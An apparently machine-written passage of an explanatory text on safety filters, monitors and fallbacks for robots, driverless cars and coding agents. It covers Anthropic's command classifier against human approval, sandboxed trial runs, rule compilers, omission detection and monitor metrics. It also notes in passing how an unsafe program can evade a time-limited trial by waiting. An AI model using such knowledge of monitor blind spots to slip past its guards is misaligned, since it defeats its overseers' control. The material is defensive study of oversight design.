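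Human review may stop fewer dangerous commands than a classifier does. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary approval requests. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. They had nothing of their own at stake in the test environment, so they may have been less careful than usual.

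By August 2026 Anthropic had also given the classifier facts it previously lacked. It now receives the state of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved work, and the destination's visibility (public or private) before the agent uploads code. If the automatic mode isn't available, the session starts with manual approval, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), so the design fails closed in this case.

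### Effects that the command does not mention

Giving a guard extra facts helps only if somebody knows which facts to supply. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, a routine command that deletes old build files and rebuilds the program. The project's Makefile defines what "clean" deletes. In one project it deletes only the build folder, and in another it deletes the source code and its history. A guard that receives only the command can't distinguish the two cases.

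The Caper system runs the command first, inside a container (an isolated environment) that it can restore to its earlier state. It records which files changed, which protected files the command read and which network connections the command tried to make. A language model compares this record with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes. Otherwise, Caper restores the container and tells the agent why.

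Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems, including Anthropic's. On 682 tasks where a careless agent could cause harm, harm occurred in 6.7% with Caper and in 14.8% to 21.2% with the others. On 102 tasks where an ordinary-looking tool destroyed a file, harm occurred in 7.8% with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with the others. Each of these 102 tasks also had a harmless version with the same request and command, and Caper blocked only 1% of the harmless versions. The team ran each task once per system, but chance is unlikely to explain the large differences on the second test.

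A trial run can also give false reassurance. Caper blocks outside connections because it can't undo their effects, so a script that deletes files only after a successful download would look harmless. The report therefore states whether the command finished, what the recording covered and how many events it left out. The instructions also warn the language model that a command may be unsafe even if the report lists no connection attempts and no access to passwords or keys.

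### LabGuard and the unregistered substance

Rules written in advance avoid the cost of a trial run, but they depend on a list of the things they apply to. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, turn written laboratory rules into checks on a robot's actions. One of their examples is a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient in bleach:

1. A language model converts the sentence into a record. It contains the type of rule, the two substances, the condition to test, the actions covered (pour, transfer and mix), the severity and the response, which is to block.
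2. A compiler looks up the substances in a registry and builds a check from the record. It rejects the record if it can't find a substance or has no check of the required type.
3. When the robot is about to pour, the check compares the substance with the contents of the destination container, and blocks the action if the two are incompatible.

The check in step 3 counts two substances as compatible if neither is on the other's list of incompatible substances. This makes the closed-world assumption, since any pair that nobody has listed counts as compatible.

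Suppose the laboratory buys a new cleaning product whose manual warns against mixing it with acid, and nobody adds the product to the registry. Even if the language model translates the warning correctly, the compiler rejects the rule because it can't find the product. This avoids a check based on a guess, but the warning has no effect unless somebody reads the rejection message.

If the robot is then told to pour the product into acid, the product is on no list, so the definition taken literally counts the pair as compatible and the robot pours. This is an inference, because Yang and colleagues define the lookup only for registered substances and don't describe what happens to others. The program might stop with an error instead. If somebody registered the product without listing what it reacts with, the lookup is defined and the robot would pour it.

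In the paper's replay of 70 unsafe scenarios, the full LabGuard system caught 41. With perfect translations written by people, it caught 54. The other 16 needed types of check that LabGuard doesn't have, such as tracking heat from a reaction. Missing check types therefore caused more of the full system's misses than translation errors, which caused 13. Even with perfect translations, the checks raised four false alarms in 30 safe scenarios.

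The paper also reports that unsafe events fell from 39.5% with an untrained translator to 23.8% with LabGuard's trained one. This comparison doesn't show how much safer a guarded robot is than an unguarded one. In another test, the team left all rules about hydrochloric acid out of the training data, and the system still did well on them. But the acid stayed in the registry, so the test doesn't cover an unregistered substance.

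In simulated laboratory tasks, LabGuard intervened in at most 0.5% of steps and didn't reduce the robot's success rate. However, the guard itself logged the violations, so a reaction missing from its lists would not appear in the log. Yang and colleagues note that they have not established safety in a real laboratory.

A builder could fix the lookup by marking each pair as incompatible, reviewed and compatible, or not reviewed. The robot would pour only if the pair was marked reviewed and compatible. With 200 substances, people would have to review 19,900 pairs. Sorting the substances into 10 chemical groups would reduce this to 55 combinations, including pairs within a group, though some substances would need individual entries. If the system rejects a rule because it contains an unknown name, it should also block every action involving that name until somebody resolves the problem.

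### Asking a language model what is missing

Somebody still has to notice when a rule, a reading or a substance is missing, and a builder might hope to leave this to a language model. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version of this task on poems, number sequences and code changes. Each of 14 models received the original document and a copy with about 10% of its lines removed, and had to list the missing lines.

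The best model at finding removed lines, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, had an average F1 of 71.2. On code changes, no model scored above 40. Fu and colleagues also tested three of the models on finding added lines. These models scored about 99% on poems and at least 86% on code, but their scores on removed lines were 56.9% lower on average. The team suspects that the attention mechanism, which lets a model relate parts of a text to each other, works poorly for gaps because a gap leaves nothing to attend to.

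Putting a placeholder wherever a line was missing raised scores by 35.7% on average. Placeholders would also help in a guard. If a report includes the line "side passage: no reading" instead of leaving the side passage out, a language model has something to respond to.

These models date from early 2025 or before, and giving a model tools may help more than switching to a newer one. In a May 2026 entry on Wizwand's leaderboard *Omission Detection on AbsenceBench (val)*, an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used a code-based pipeline and scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on numbers, but only 44.7 on code changes. If the complete original is available, an ordinary program can compare the two versions line by line without a language model.

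Guards rarely have a complete original to compare against, so their task is closer to the review of medical notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), where a model compares a note with the conversation it summarises. In the paper's main example, a model judging the note as a whole passed it even after the researchers had removed a critical examination finding. A second method, which checked the facts from the conversation one at a time, identified the missing finding. But when the note's conclusion still mentioned the finding, neither method detected that it was missing from the examination record.

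A builder might also ask a language model which hazards a guard's list leaves out. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tests a related task, reviewing lists of acceptable answers. Models with 7 to 14 billion parameters detected wrong entries six to seven times as often as missing ones. When two entries were missing, they found them only 10% to 15% of the time. GPT-5.1 detected wrong entries about 1.4 to 1.5 times as often as missing ones, but the paper attributes this smaller gap to the model proposing additions more readily, not to it being better at finding what is missing. Such a model can still be useful for brainstorming hazards, as long as nobody takes a lack of suggestions as evidence that the list is complete.

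### Following a stated reading of "not"

A language model that judges permissions also has to apply "not" as the rules intend. Bao and colleagues tested this in September 2026 with small sets of rules whose answer depends on the reading. For the two robots described earlier, each allowed into the corridor unless the other goes, the question "does robot A enter?" has a different answer under each of the four readings in the test:

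- If one consistent solution is enough, the answer is yes.
- If A has to enter in every consistent solution, the answer is no.
- Under a three-valued reading called well-founded semantics, the answer is "undefined".
- Under Prolog's negation as failure, the search never ends.

Solvers computed the correct answers for 120 sets of rules. The prompt told each model which reading to use. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

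| Model | One solution | Every solution | Three-valued | Prolog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 100 | 98 | 81 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-coder 32B | 72 | 61 | 74 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 72 | 64 | 31 | 43 |
| Llama3-8B | 62 | 67 | 36 | 31 |

The two strongest models made no errors. Most of the older o4-mini's errors came from correctly finding part of the problem undefined and then treating it as false, the same mistake a filter makes when it treats "unknown" as "no hazard". Llama3-8B gave a definite yes or no 74% of the time when the right answer was "undefined". The three open models also changed their answer in more than half of the cases when only the order of the rules changed.

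The weaker results matter because guards are often small so that they can answer quickly. Qwen3Guard's largest version has 8 billion parameters, the same as Llama3-8B. The perfect scores are also limited evidence, because the problems were artificial and all about the same size, and every relevant rule was in the prompt. A model can apply "unknown" correctly and still not notice that a sensor report is missing.

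A solver can handle the logic for a small model. Bao and colleagues had the open models only translate the rules into a program, and a solver then found the three-valued answer. Accuracy on a separate set of problems rose from 49–62% to 74–95%, and most of the remaining errors came from faulty translations.

*PrologMCP* (Mensfelt, Prabhakaran and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gain for stronger models. On problems chosen because negation makes them difficult, models that used Prolog answered 99% to 100% correctly, compared with 94% to 95% for models that reasoned in text. The paper's tool also reports when a search has reached its depth limit, so the calling program can distinguish an unfinished search from a failed one.

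### Deny lists, allow lists and hybrids

These designs differ most in how they treat an action nobody foresaw:

| Design | An unforeseen action | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deny list | Runs | Every gap in the list is a permission |
| Narrow allow list | Stops or goes to a person | Many requests for approval |
| Allow list with a broad entry, such as "run Python" | Runs if it fits the entry | Little protection behind a strict appearance |
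| Allow list, with a classifier for the rest | Depends on what the classifier has learned and receives | Errors that are hard to predict |
| Trial run in a container | Runs there first, then a model judges the effects | Extra time, and no test of outside effects |

Anthropic found that about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written allow rules for shell commands. Many of these rules permitted any command, or any Python program, which is nearly as broad. The automatic mode ignores these broad rules, though Anthropic concedes that its list of them will always be incomplete.

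A deny list still works well alongside another design. Anthropic uses one for actions that the classifier must never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. If an action is missing from the list, the classifier still reviews it.

An allow list can be stricter when the agent's work is less varied. Suppose an agent plans the corridor robot's deliveries and takes 200 actions a day. If 95% of them match narrow rules, a person has to review only 10 a day and can read each one properly. For a general coding agent, perhaps only 60% would match, which leaves 80 requests a day out of 200. Anthropic's testers were approving almost every dangerous command well before that point, so a classifier or a trial run is probably better for that agent's unlisted actions.

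## Choosing what to do when the answer is unknown

A classifier, a trial run and a human reviewer can all fail to settle whether an action is safe, and the machine has to do something in the meantime. The right response depends on how likely the hazard is, given the evidence the filter has and hasn't received, and on the downsides of each response.

### How much an empty report proves

After an empty report, the chance that a person is in the corridor is about 1 in 3,900 if the detector is working and still 1 in 200 if the camera is dead. Both figures, given earlier, follow from Bayes' rule:

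odds after = odds before × (chance of an empty report if a person is there) / (chance of an empty report if nobody is there)

Before the report, the odds that somebody is there are 1 to 199. To update them after an empty report, we multiply by the probability of an empty report if somebody is there, divided by its probability if nobody is. This ratio is 0.05/0.98, or about 1/20, for the working detector. For the dead camera it is 1, because the report is empty whether or not somebody is there.

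Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, shows when absence of evidence is evidence of absence. A lack of reported tracks in the snow around a cabin is some evidence that no bear has visited, because a bear would probably have left tracks. But it is no evidence if nobody looked, or if a friend in the cabin covers up bear tracks, because no tracks would be reported either way. A missing hazard report is evidence that there is no hazard only to the extent that a hazard would have been reported.

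The builder often doesn't know whether the camera is working. If it is not working at 10% of crossings and the filter can't tell which ones, an empty report still leaves a chance of about 1 in 1,300 that something is there.

### Two sensors that go blind together

The robot's second sensor misses 10% of people. If its errors are independent of the main detector's, two empty reports leave a chance of about 1 in 38,000. But dust, low sun or a failed power supply could blind both sensors at once. If this happens 1% of the time and the filter doesn't detect it, the chances of two empty reports are:

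- with a person there, 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.10 ≈ 0.015
- with nobody there, 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.961.

The odds are now 1/199 × 0.015/0.961, or about 1 in 13,000. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

Two thirds of the remaining misses come from failures that blind both sensors at once, so better detectors would help little. Even if neither sensor ever missed a person while working, the chance of a miss would still be about 1 in 19,000. Giving the sensors separate power supplies, or regularly checking that both can detect a fixed marker, would help more. A check that caught nine in ten of the shared failures would lower the chance to about 1 in 32,000.

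### The threshold for going ahead

A needless stop costs 1 unit and a collision costs 10,000. Let *p* be the chance that a person is in the corridor, and assume pessimistically that the robot hits anyone who is there. The average costs are:

- crossing: 10,000 × *p*
- waiting: 1 × (1 − *p*), since the stop is needless only if nobody is there.

Crossing has a lower expected loss than waiting if *p* is below 1/10,001. After one empty report, the expected loss from crossing is about 2.6 units, so the robot should wait. After two, it is about 0.3 units if the errors are independent and 0.8 with the shared blindness, so the robot should cross in either case. With a dead camera and no other sensor, it is 50 units.

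With these penalties, a robot that has only the main detector should therefore never cross. To let it cross, its team has to improve the evidence or make a collision less harmful.

The answer changes with the costs:

| Costs | Threshold | One empty report (1 in 3,900) | Two, with shared blindness (1 in 13,000) | Two, independent (1 in 38,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1 in 10,000 | Wait | Cross | Cross |
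| Collision costs 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Cross | Cross | Cross |
| Collision costs 20,000 | 1 in 20,000 | Wait | Wait | Cross |
| Collision costs 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Needless stop costs 5 | 1 in 2,000 | Cross | Cross | Cross |

The right choice also changes with the time of day. If people are present at 1 in 20 crossings during a shift change, even two independent reports of an empty crossing leave a chance of about 1 in 3,700 that someone is there, and the robot should wait.

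Any threshold implies how many needless stops a team would accept to avoid one collision, though teams may find that comparison distasteful. Converting the threshold into a collision frequency is a good way to check it. With two sensors that share a 1% blindness, a robot that makes 100 crossings a day would hit somebody about every four and a half months. If that is unacceptable, as it would be in most buildings, the team has to treat one collision as worse than 10,000 needless stops.

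*TASC* (2026), a study of a robot that learned to move through simulated crowds, shows how a penalty for delay can be introduced unnoticed. Training penalised the robot as heavily for running out of time as for a collision. The robot rarely ran out of time, but its collision rate with ten pedestrians was 17.4%. According to the paper, both results were likely due to these incentives and to simulated pedestrians who walk into a stopped robot. The paper also notes that a temporary stop is the safer failure among real people.

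### Looking again and slowing down

The calculation above covers only crossing and waiting, but a machine can usually do other things too. The easiest is to look again. A new image a tenth of a second later can make up for a lost message, a stale reading or a flash of glare, but a detector that misses a crouching person will probably miss them again. If it misses four out of five of the people it missed the first time, two empty reports from the main detector alone leave a chance of about 1 in 4,800 that someone is there, compared with about 1 in 76,000 if its errors were independent from one image to the next. Moving the camera to a different angle should help more than repeating the same view.

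The filter also has to count the reports that raise an alarm, because a robot that keeps looking until it gets one empty report will often get one even when a person is in front of it. If each look has a 5% chance of missing the person and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss in 20 looks is 64%. Looking again also takes time, and that delay was the problem with Uber's action suppression.

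Slowing down adds a small loss, but it shortens the stopping distance and softens any impact. At 0.5 m/s the robot has a ninth of the kinetic energy it has at 1.5 m/s. If a collision at the lower speed is a loss of 1,000 units, one empty report is enough to justify proceeding. A dead camera is still not enough, because the average loss from crossing would be 5 units.

Slowing down doesn't help with an open hatch, which the robot can fall into at any speed, or with a software agent about to delete a file. It also keeps the robot in the corridor longer. A 12-metre crossing takes 24 seconds instead of 8, which gives more people time to walk in.

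### Asking a person

Waymo's driverless cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may proceed, and wait for the answer. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests for confirmation created a backlog. Some cars stood waiting at intersections.

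Waymo (2026) told the state's utilities regulator in a filing that the backlog began at about 5 p.m. and that the company suspended its service at 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. The count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect of the backlog.

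The city's account, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), reports that one stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and another blocked a fire crew heading to a working fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The city concedes that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut in its records.

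Asking an attendant works well as long as the machines are unsure at different times. If 20 corridor robots each ask one question an hour and each answer takes two minutes, one attendant can handle the 40 minutes of work. If a network fault makes every robot ask every ten minutes, they create four hours of work each hour, and the queue grows until the fault ends. This is a common-cause failure, like one condition blinding two sensors, except that it overloads the fallback.

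Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in such requests and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out, so that its cars need to ask less often. One person's judgement can then replace thousands of separate answers, but a mistake would affect every car in the region.

People also give wrong answers. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a case in Austin, Texas. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. Nobody was hurt. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

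The car's first response was right, but it abandoned that response after one answer. A filter can treat a person's answer as another reading with its own error rate. If assistants wrongly answer "no" for 1 in 50 active buses, and the car starts at even odds, a "no" still leaves about a 2% chance that children are boarding. That risk is far too high to drive on, so the car should keep waiting until the bus has visibly retracted its stop arms, or at least until a second person has looked.

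### Handing over and stopping

A person who is handed control of the machine needs time to understand the situation. The Tempe operator had 0.2 seconds. The system must also detect that it needs help, and NHTSA is investigating Tesla's software for failing to do so.

A driverless car has no driver to hand over to, so the driving can fall to whoever is nearby. According to SFMTA, firefighters who find a driverless car in their way first try hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's speaker system. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release control to the firefighters. Each step takes them away from the emergency.

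Stopping is usually the safest response for one slow robot in a corridor, and it needs the least information. But it is dangerous on a railway crossing, in a fast traffic lane, or in front of an ambulance. Even in a corridor, a robot that stops during a fire alarm could block an escape route.

Builders therefore add more elaborate fallbacks, such as pulling over to the side of the road, but these also depend on perception. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a collision in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver's car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise driverless car, which braked hard but also hit her. Instead of staying put, the Cruise car then pulled over and dragged her forward, because its software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision.

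Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen every 10 million to 100 million miles. It recalled the software on 950 vehicles and changed it so that a car would stay put in such a case.

The Cruise car had already stopped when it made the mistake of pulling over. Pulling over was a new action that needed its own permission, including positive evidence that nobody was under or beside the car. The corridor robot's team could apply the same rule to a fire alarm. The robot would leave the escape route only if it had a clear view of the floor around it. Otherwise it would stay where it was and call for help. It would still block some routes, which is a reason to keep it out of escape routes too narrow for people to get past it.

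### Robots that freeze in crowds

Caution can cause problems even when there is no emergency. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) describes the freezing robot problem. Once a crowd becomes complex enough, the robot's planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes needless manoeuvres.

The robot can freeze when its planner predicts where each person might go, because the possible areas grow with time and soon cover the whole floor. More accurate prediction would not be enough to solve the problem. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, showed that the robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where each person would walk. When people approach shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap. In reality they would make room, but the planner treats their movements as independent of the robot's.

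Trautman's remedy was to predict everyone's path jointly, including the robot's. The method starts with a separate prediction for each path and multiplies these predictions by a factor for each pair of paths. The factor is close to 1 when two paths stay far apart and falls as they get closer. This makes futures in which the people and the robot make way for each other more likely than futures in which they collide, and the robot follows the most likely future.

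In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested several navigation methods on a robot that had to travel six metres through a university cafeteria at lunchtime. Over 488 runs, a planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative one. At densities near one person per square metre, the cooperative planner did about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control.

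This is strong evidence against the idea that assuming the worst about people is always safest. A planner that expects nobody to yield takes evasive action, and Trautman's thesis shows a run in which the robot hit a wall while trying to make way. The test conditions were favourable, though. An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot, which probably affected people's behaviour, and the robot tracked people with ceiling cameras.

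Assuming that people will cooperate is also a default, and it fails when someone hasn't noticed the robot. The cafeteria team found that people in a crowd hardly noticed their first, smaller design, so they gave the robot a sun hat and a body the size of a human torso. A filter that assumes people will step aside should still be able to stop the robot if someone doesn't.

Later results are encouraging but limited. *HiCrowd* (2026) reports 20 trials in a busy science museum without a collision or a freeze, but the robot moved at no more than 1 m/s and only while a supervisor held its handle. Twenty trials without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) notes that many demonstrations in dense crowds do not test densities beyond those in training, so it is unclear whether their success would carry over to those densities.

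### Ignored alarms and needless braking

False alarms can make a filter less safe if a person has to respond to them. The corridor robot's main detector raises a false alarm at only 2% of empty crossings, but because people are rare, about four in five of its alarms are false. If either sensor can raise an alarm, almost nine in ten alarms are false.

Suppose the robot asks an attendant whether to proceed after each alarm. If the sensors' errors are independent, the second sensor cuts the share of people the system misses from 5% to 0.5%. But if the extra false alarms cause alarm fatigue, and the attendant tells the robot to proceed after just 1 in 22 of the alarms caused by real people, the gain disappears. The figures from Metrorail and from Anthropic's paid testers suggest that this rate is easy to reach. The filter can reduce the attendant's burden by looking again before it asks, and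 by stopping without asking when the evidence of a person is strong.

Needless braking is the most common complaint about cautious cars, and a large US investigation offers some evidence of how much harm it does. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closes a case the agency opened in February 2022, after 314 drivers complained that their Teslas slowed down for no visible reason. The case covered about 695,000 cars from model years 2021 and 2022. NHTSA counted about 25,900 incidents, mostly from Tesla's own records, and identified no collisions.

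Typically, a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, which ranges from gentle slowing to nearly emergency braking. This often happened in sunshine with shadows on the road. The cars stayed in their lanes, and drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. Some of Tesla's data fitted the timing of its switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

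NHTSA closed the case without action, citing a low demonstrated hazard. Its document gives the closing date as 29 June 2026, though the news came out in July. The agency says that closing the case does not rule out a defect.

The record suggests that a single brief slowdown does little harm, at least when an attentive driver can cancel it. It doesn't show the same for a driverless car, which has nobody to press the accelerator, or for a full stop on a motorway. Complaints also leave out drivers who stopped using the feature and so lost its protection.

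Lost time is easier to measure. The simulated driving guard described earlier, for instance, made penalties for slow driving more common. A builder should include lost time in the loss assigned to a needless stop, because if that loss were 5 units instead of 1, the robot could cross after only one empty report.

### Why some safe programs stay blocked

For software agents that submit programs, a theorem from November 2026 limits how far a builder can avoid needless refusals by writing more rules. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads a program and decides whether it may run. One rule is that the program must never perform a certain operation, called "opening the safe" in the paper.

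The theorem makes three main assumptions:

- Programs can express any computation, with no limit on time or memory.
- The rule judges only what a program visibly does.
- Every approval needs a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check.

Under these assumptions, no finite rulebook can approve all the safe programs and no unsafe ones. The proof has four steps:

1. Take any puzzle that a computer can search for a solution, and write the program "search for a solution, and open the safe if you find one".
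2. This program is safe exactly if the puzzle has no solution.
3. A complete rulebook would therefore have a certificate for every puzzle that has no solution.
4. Searching for a certificate and for a solution at the same time would then settle every puzzle. That would solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in all cases.

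One such program checks even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when the paper appeared.

Adding rules can't get every safe program approved. For any rulebook that never approves an unsafe program, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for its own certificate and opens the safe if it finds one. Approving this program would make it unsafe, so the rulebook can't approve it. The program therefore never finds a certificate and never opens the safe, which means it is safe but remains blocked. This program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the certificates.

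The theorem concerns computation. It assumes that the rule and the environment are fixed and that the gatekeeper can read the whole program, so it differs from the qualification problem, in which nobody can list all the relevant circumstances. The theorem also does not apply directly to the corridor robot, whose crossing is a short action and whose main difficulty is missing information.

Under default deny, a gatekeeper that requires certificates will always refuse infinitely many safe programs, so a refusal shows only that no certificate was found. This doesn't justify allowing everything that isn't on a deny list, which would let unsafe programs through. Pérez-Acle also proves that unsafe programs are easier to confirm than safe ones, since anyone who runs an unsafe program for long enough will see it open the safe. But that evidence comes too late unless something, such as a sandbox,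 intercepts the operation.

A time limit makes the question answerable, because the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation until the limit. No method that is always right can be much faster than this on every program, because a program can run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of the verdict. Any verdict that comes early enough for the program to do this is wrong.

These are worst cases, and ordinary programs are much easier to check. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, and certificates settled 98.2% of them for the safe-opening rule. Among random programs of 24 instructions, a trial of 8 steps missed 30% of the unsafe ones. A trial of 128 steps missed none, but an attacker can evade it by writing a program that does nothing unsafe until step 129.

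A gatekeeper also needs only a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing forbidden. The list can leave out other safe programs. For an agent that schedules the corridor robot, a small set of fixed commands such as "deliver to room 12" could be enough, and it is easy to check commands against such a set. Default deny then blocks useful work that falls outside the set, and a team can measure this loss by counting the refusals that people later overturn.

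Pérez-Acle also recommends phrasing requirements as something a program visibly does. Some safe programs have no certificate showing that they never send the robot into a closed corridor. But if a program reads the closure register before sending its first command, a record of the run up to that point is always enough to certify that it did. This requirement is weaker because a program can read the register and then ignore it, so the robot's own filter still has to check each crossing.

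## Testing a filter before relying on it

A reviewer can put a person in front of the corridor robot and confirm that it stops, but this tests only a hazard the sensors can detect. Many of the failures in earlier sections happened because information was missing, late or wrong. To find such failures in advance, the reviewer has to remove evidence and check whether the filter still refuses.

Hazard analysts do something similar on paper. In a method called HAZOP, as Bloomfield and Rushby describe it, they consider what would happen if each of a system's outputs were late, wrong or missing. The tests below try this on the running filter.

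### Taking the evidence away

The filter's log has to include permissions as well as refusals, with the inputs behind each decision, the time of each measurement and the checks that ran. Otherwise the reviewer can't tell a crossing based on good evidence from a lucky one. The six tests should use dummies in place of people.

1. Delete each input in turn. Take a recorded scene that the filter refuses for exactly one reason, remove an input and replay the scene. Losing information should never turn a refusal into a permission. A scene with two hazards is no use here, because one can hide a failure to handle the other. A computer can also replay every combination of present and missing inputs. The filter fails if the log contains an "allow" for a scene that it refused when it had more information.
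2. Blind each sensor. Cover the lens, unplug the cable, and shine a bright lamp into the camera, since software may find a washed-out image harder to recognise as useless than a black one. Then blind all the sensors that share a power supply. In a failing log, the object list is empty, the detector counts as working and the verdict is "allow".
3. Freeze and delay each sensor. Resend an old image with new time stamps, then hold back new images for a known time. Signs of failure are identical images that count as fresh, and permissions that start when an image arrives instead of when the camera took it.
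4. Kill the check while it runs. Do this before it reads its input, halfway through, and just before it returns a verdict. A permission with no completed check behind it is a failure, and so is a repeat of the last verdict.
5. Insert an object or action that has no label. For a software agent, this could be a new tool. The reviewer should choose it and keep it secret, because a team that knows what is coming can add it to the list. After a failed test, the log has no trace of the object or assigns it to a harmless category.
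6. Compare matched scenes. The paired routes used by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues varied how a hazard looked, while these scenes vary only whether the sensors can pick it up. Put a dummy in the open, then hide it in the side passage, and run the corridor empty as well. If the entries for the hidden dummy and the empty corridor are the same, and both end in permission to cross at full speed, the filter has treated an unseen area as empty.

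The table gives invented results for the corridor robot. Before the repairs, its filter used the rules the team wrote after reviewing each "not" and applied them only as the robot entered. The repairs are a single record for each detector reading, a count of entries in the closure register, a blinking lamp in the camera's view, permissions that last 0.7 seconds, and a sensor in the side passage.

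| Test | Before the repairs | After the repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Person in view, detector's report deleted | Crosses | Waits: no detector record |
| Corridor closed, register entry deleted | Crosses | Waits: one entry missing |
| Oil reported by hand, report deleted | Crosses | Crosses |
| Person in view, old image resent with new time stamps | Crosses | Waits: lamp pattern does not match |
| Detector killed during a crossing | Completes the crossing | Stops within 2.1 metres |
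| Ladder sticking out at chest height | Crosses | Crosses |
| Dummy hidden in the side passage | Waits | Waits |
| Same scene without the dummy | Waits | Crosses |

The 2.1 metres start where the robot was when the camera took its last good image. The robot covers half that distance before the permission lapses and the other half while it reacts and brakes.

After the repairs, the robot still crosses when it shouldn't in two tests, one with oil and one with a ladder. The team had accepted oil as a default, so the reviewer has to judge whether its reasons still hold. Nobody had thought of the ladder, which is too high for the floor sensor and matches no label, so the robot isn't ready. A range sensor that reports solid objects without naming them would probably detect the ladder.

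Before the repairs, the robot waited at the side passage whether or not anyone was there. Safety tests alone don't penalize unnecessary waiting, so the reviewer also has to measure how much useful work a filter prevents.

### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three measures for judging a monitor. Each situation in a test gets a safety score and a mission score, which reflects progress with the job. The averages of these scores give:

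- safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it
- residual hazard = safety with perfect perception − safety with the monitor
- availability cost = mission score without the monitor − mission score with it

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard without the monitor, so their sum should be the same for every monitor tested on the same data.

Suppose the robot's second sensor serves as a monitor for the main detector. In 200,000 crossings, 1,000 people are present and the main detector misses 50 of them. If the sensors' errors are independent, the second sensor catches 45 of the 50, so the safety gain is 45 people and the residual hazard is 5. The loss of availability is about 3,900 extra needless stops. The team assigns a loss of 10,000 units to a collision and 1 unit to a needless stop. If the robot hits everyone it fails to detect, the second sensor prevents 450,000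 units of loss and adds about 3,900.

A filter's test results depend heavily on what is measured. Guerin and colleagues ran 53 simulations of a car approaching a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars, with image faults such as smoke and sun flare. Their monitor stopped the car if the image lost contrast or the detections changed implausibly. When they scored single images by whether the monitor caught the detector's errors, it removed about three quarters of the hazard with a 6.5% loss of availability. When they scored accidents, it prevented only four of about eight and reduced driving time by 80%, partly because they counted each run as over once the car braked.

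A monitor can also make a system less safe. In a test of emergency drone landings, when the monitor rejected a good landing site, sometimes only worse ones were left, so its safety gain could be negative.

### A 2025 test of a perception monitor

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, used the three measures on a monitor that predicts when a car's object detector will be unreliable. The monitor learns readable rules from the weather, the type of road, the time of day and the image quality. They compared it with other learned monitors and with random alarms, on street images from conditions in which the detector had seemed reliable. These are the results for hazardous misses, meaning missed cars in the part of the scene that matters for a collision:

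| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable rules | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.032 |
| Neural network | 0.0048 | 0.0009 | 0.769 |
| Naive Bayes (a simple statistical classifier) | 0.0022 | 0.0035 | 0.391 |
| Decision tree | 0.0011 | 0.0038 | 0.396 |
| Random alarms | 0.0015 | 0.0023 | 0.431 |

The readable rules rarely raised an alarm, so they rejected few harmless images, but they caught none of the hazardous misses. The neural network caught about 85% of the misses, but it also rejected about 77% of the harmless images. Random alarms at that rate would have caught about 77% of the misses.

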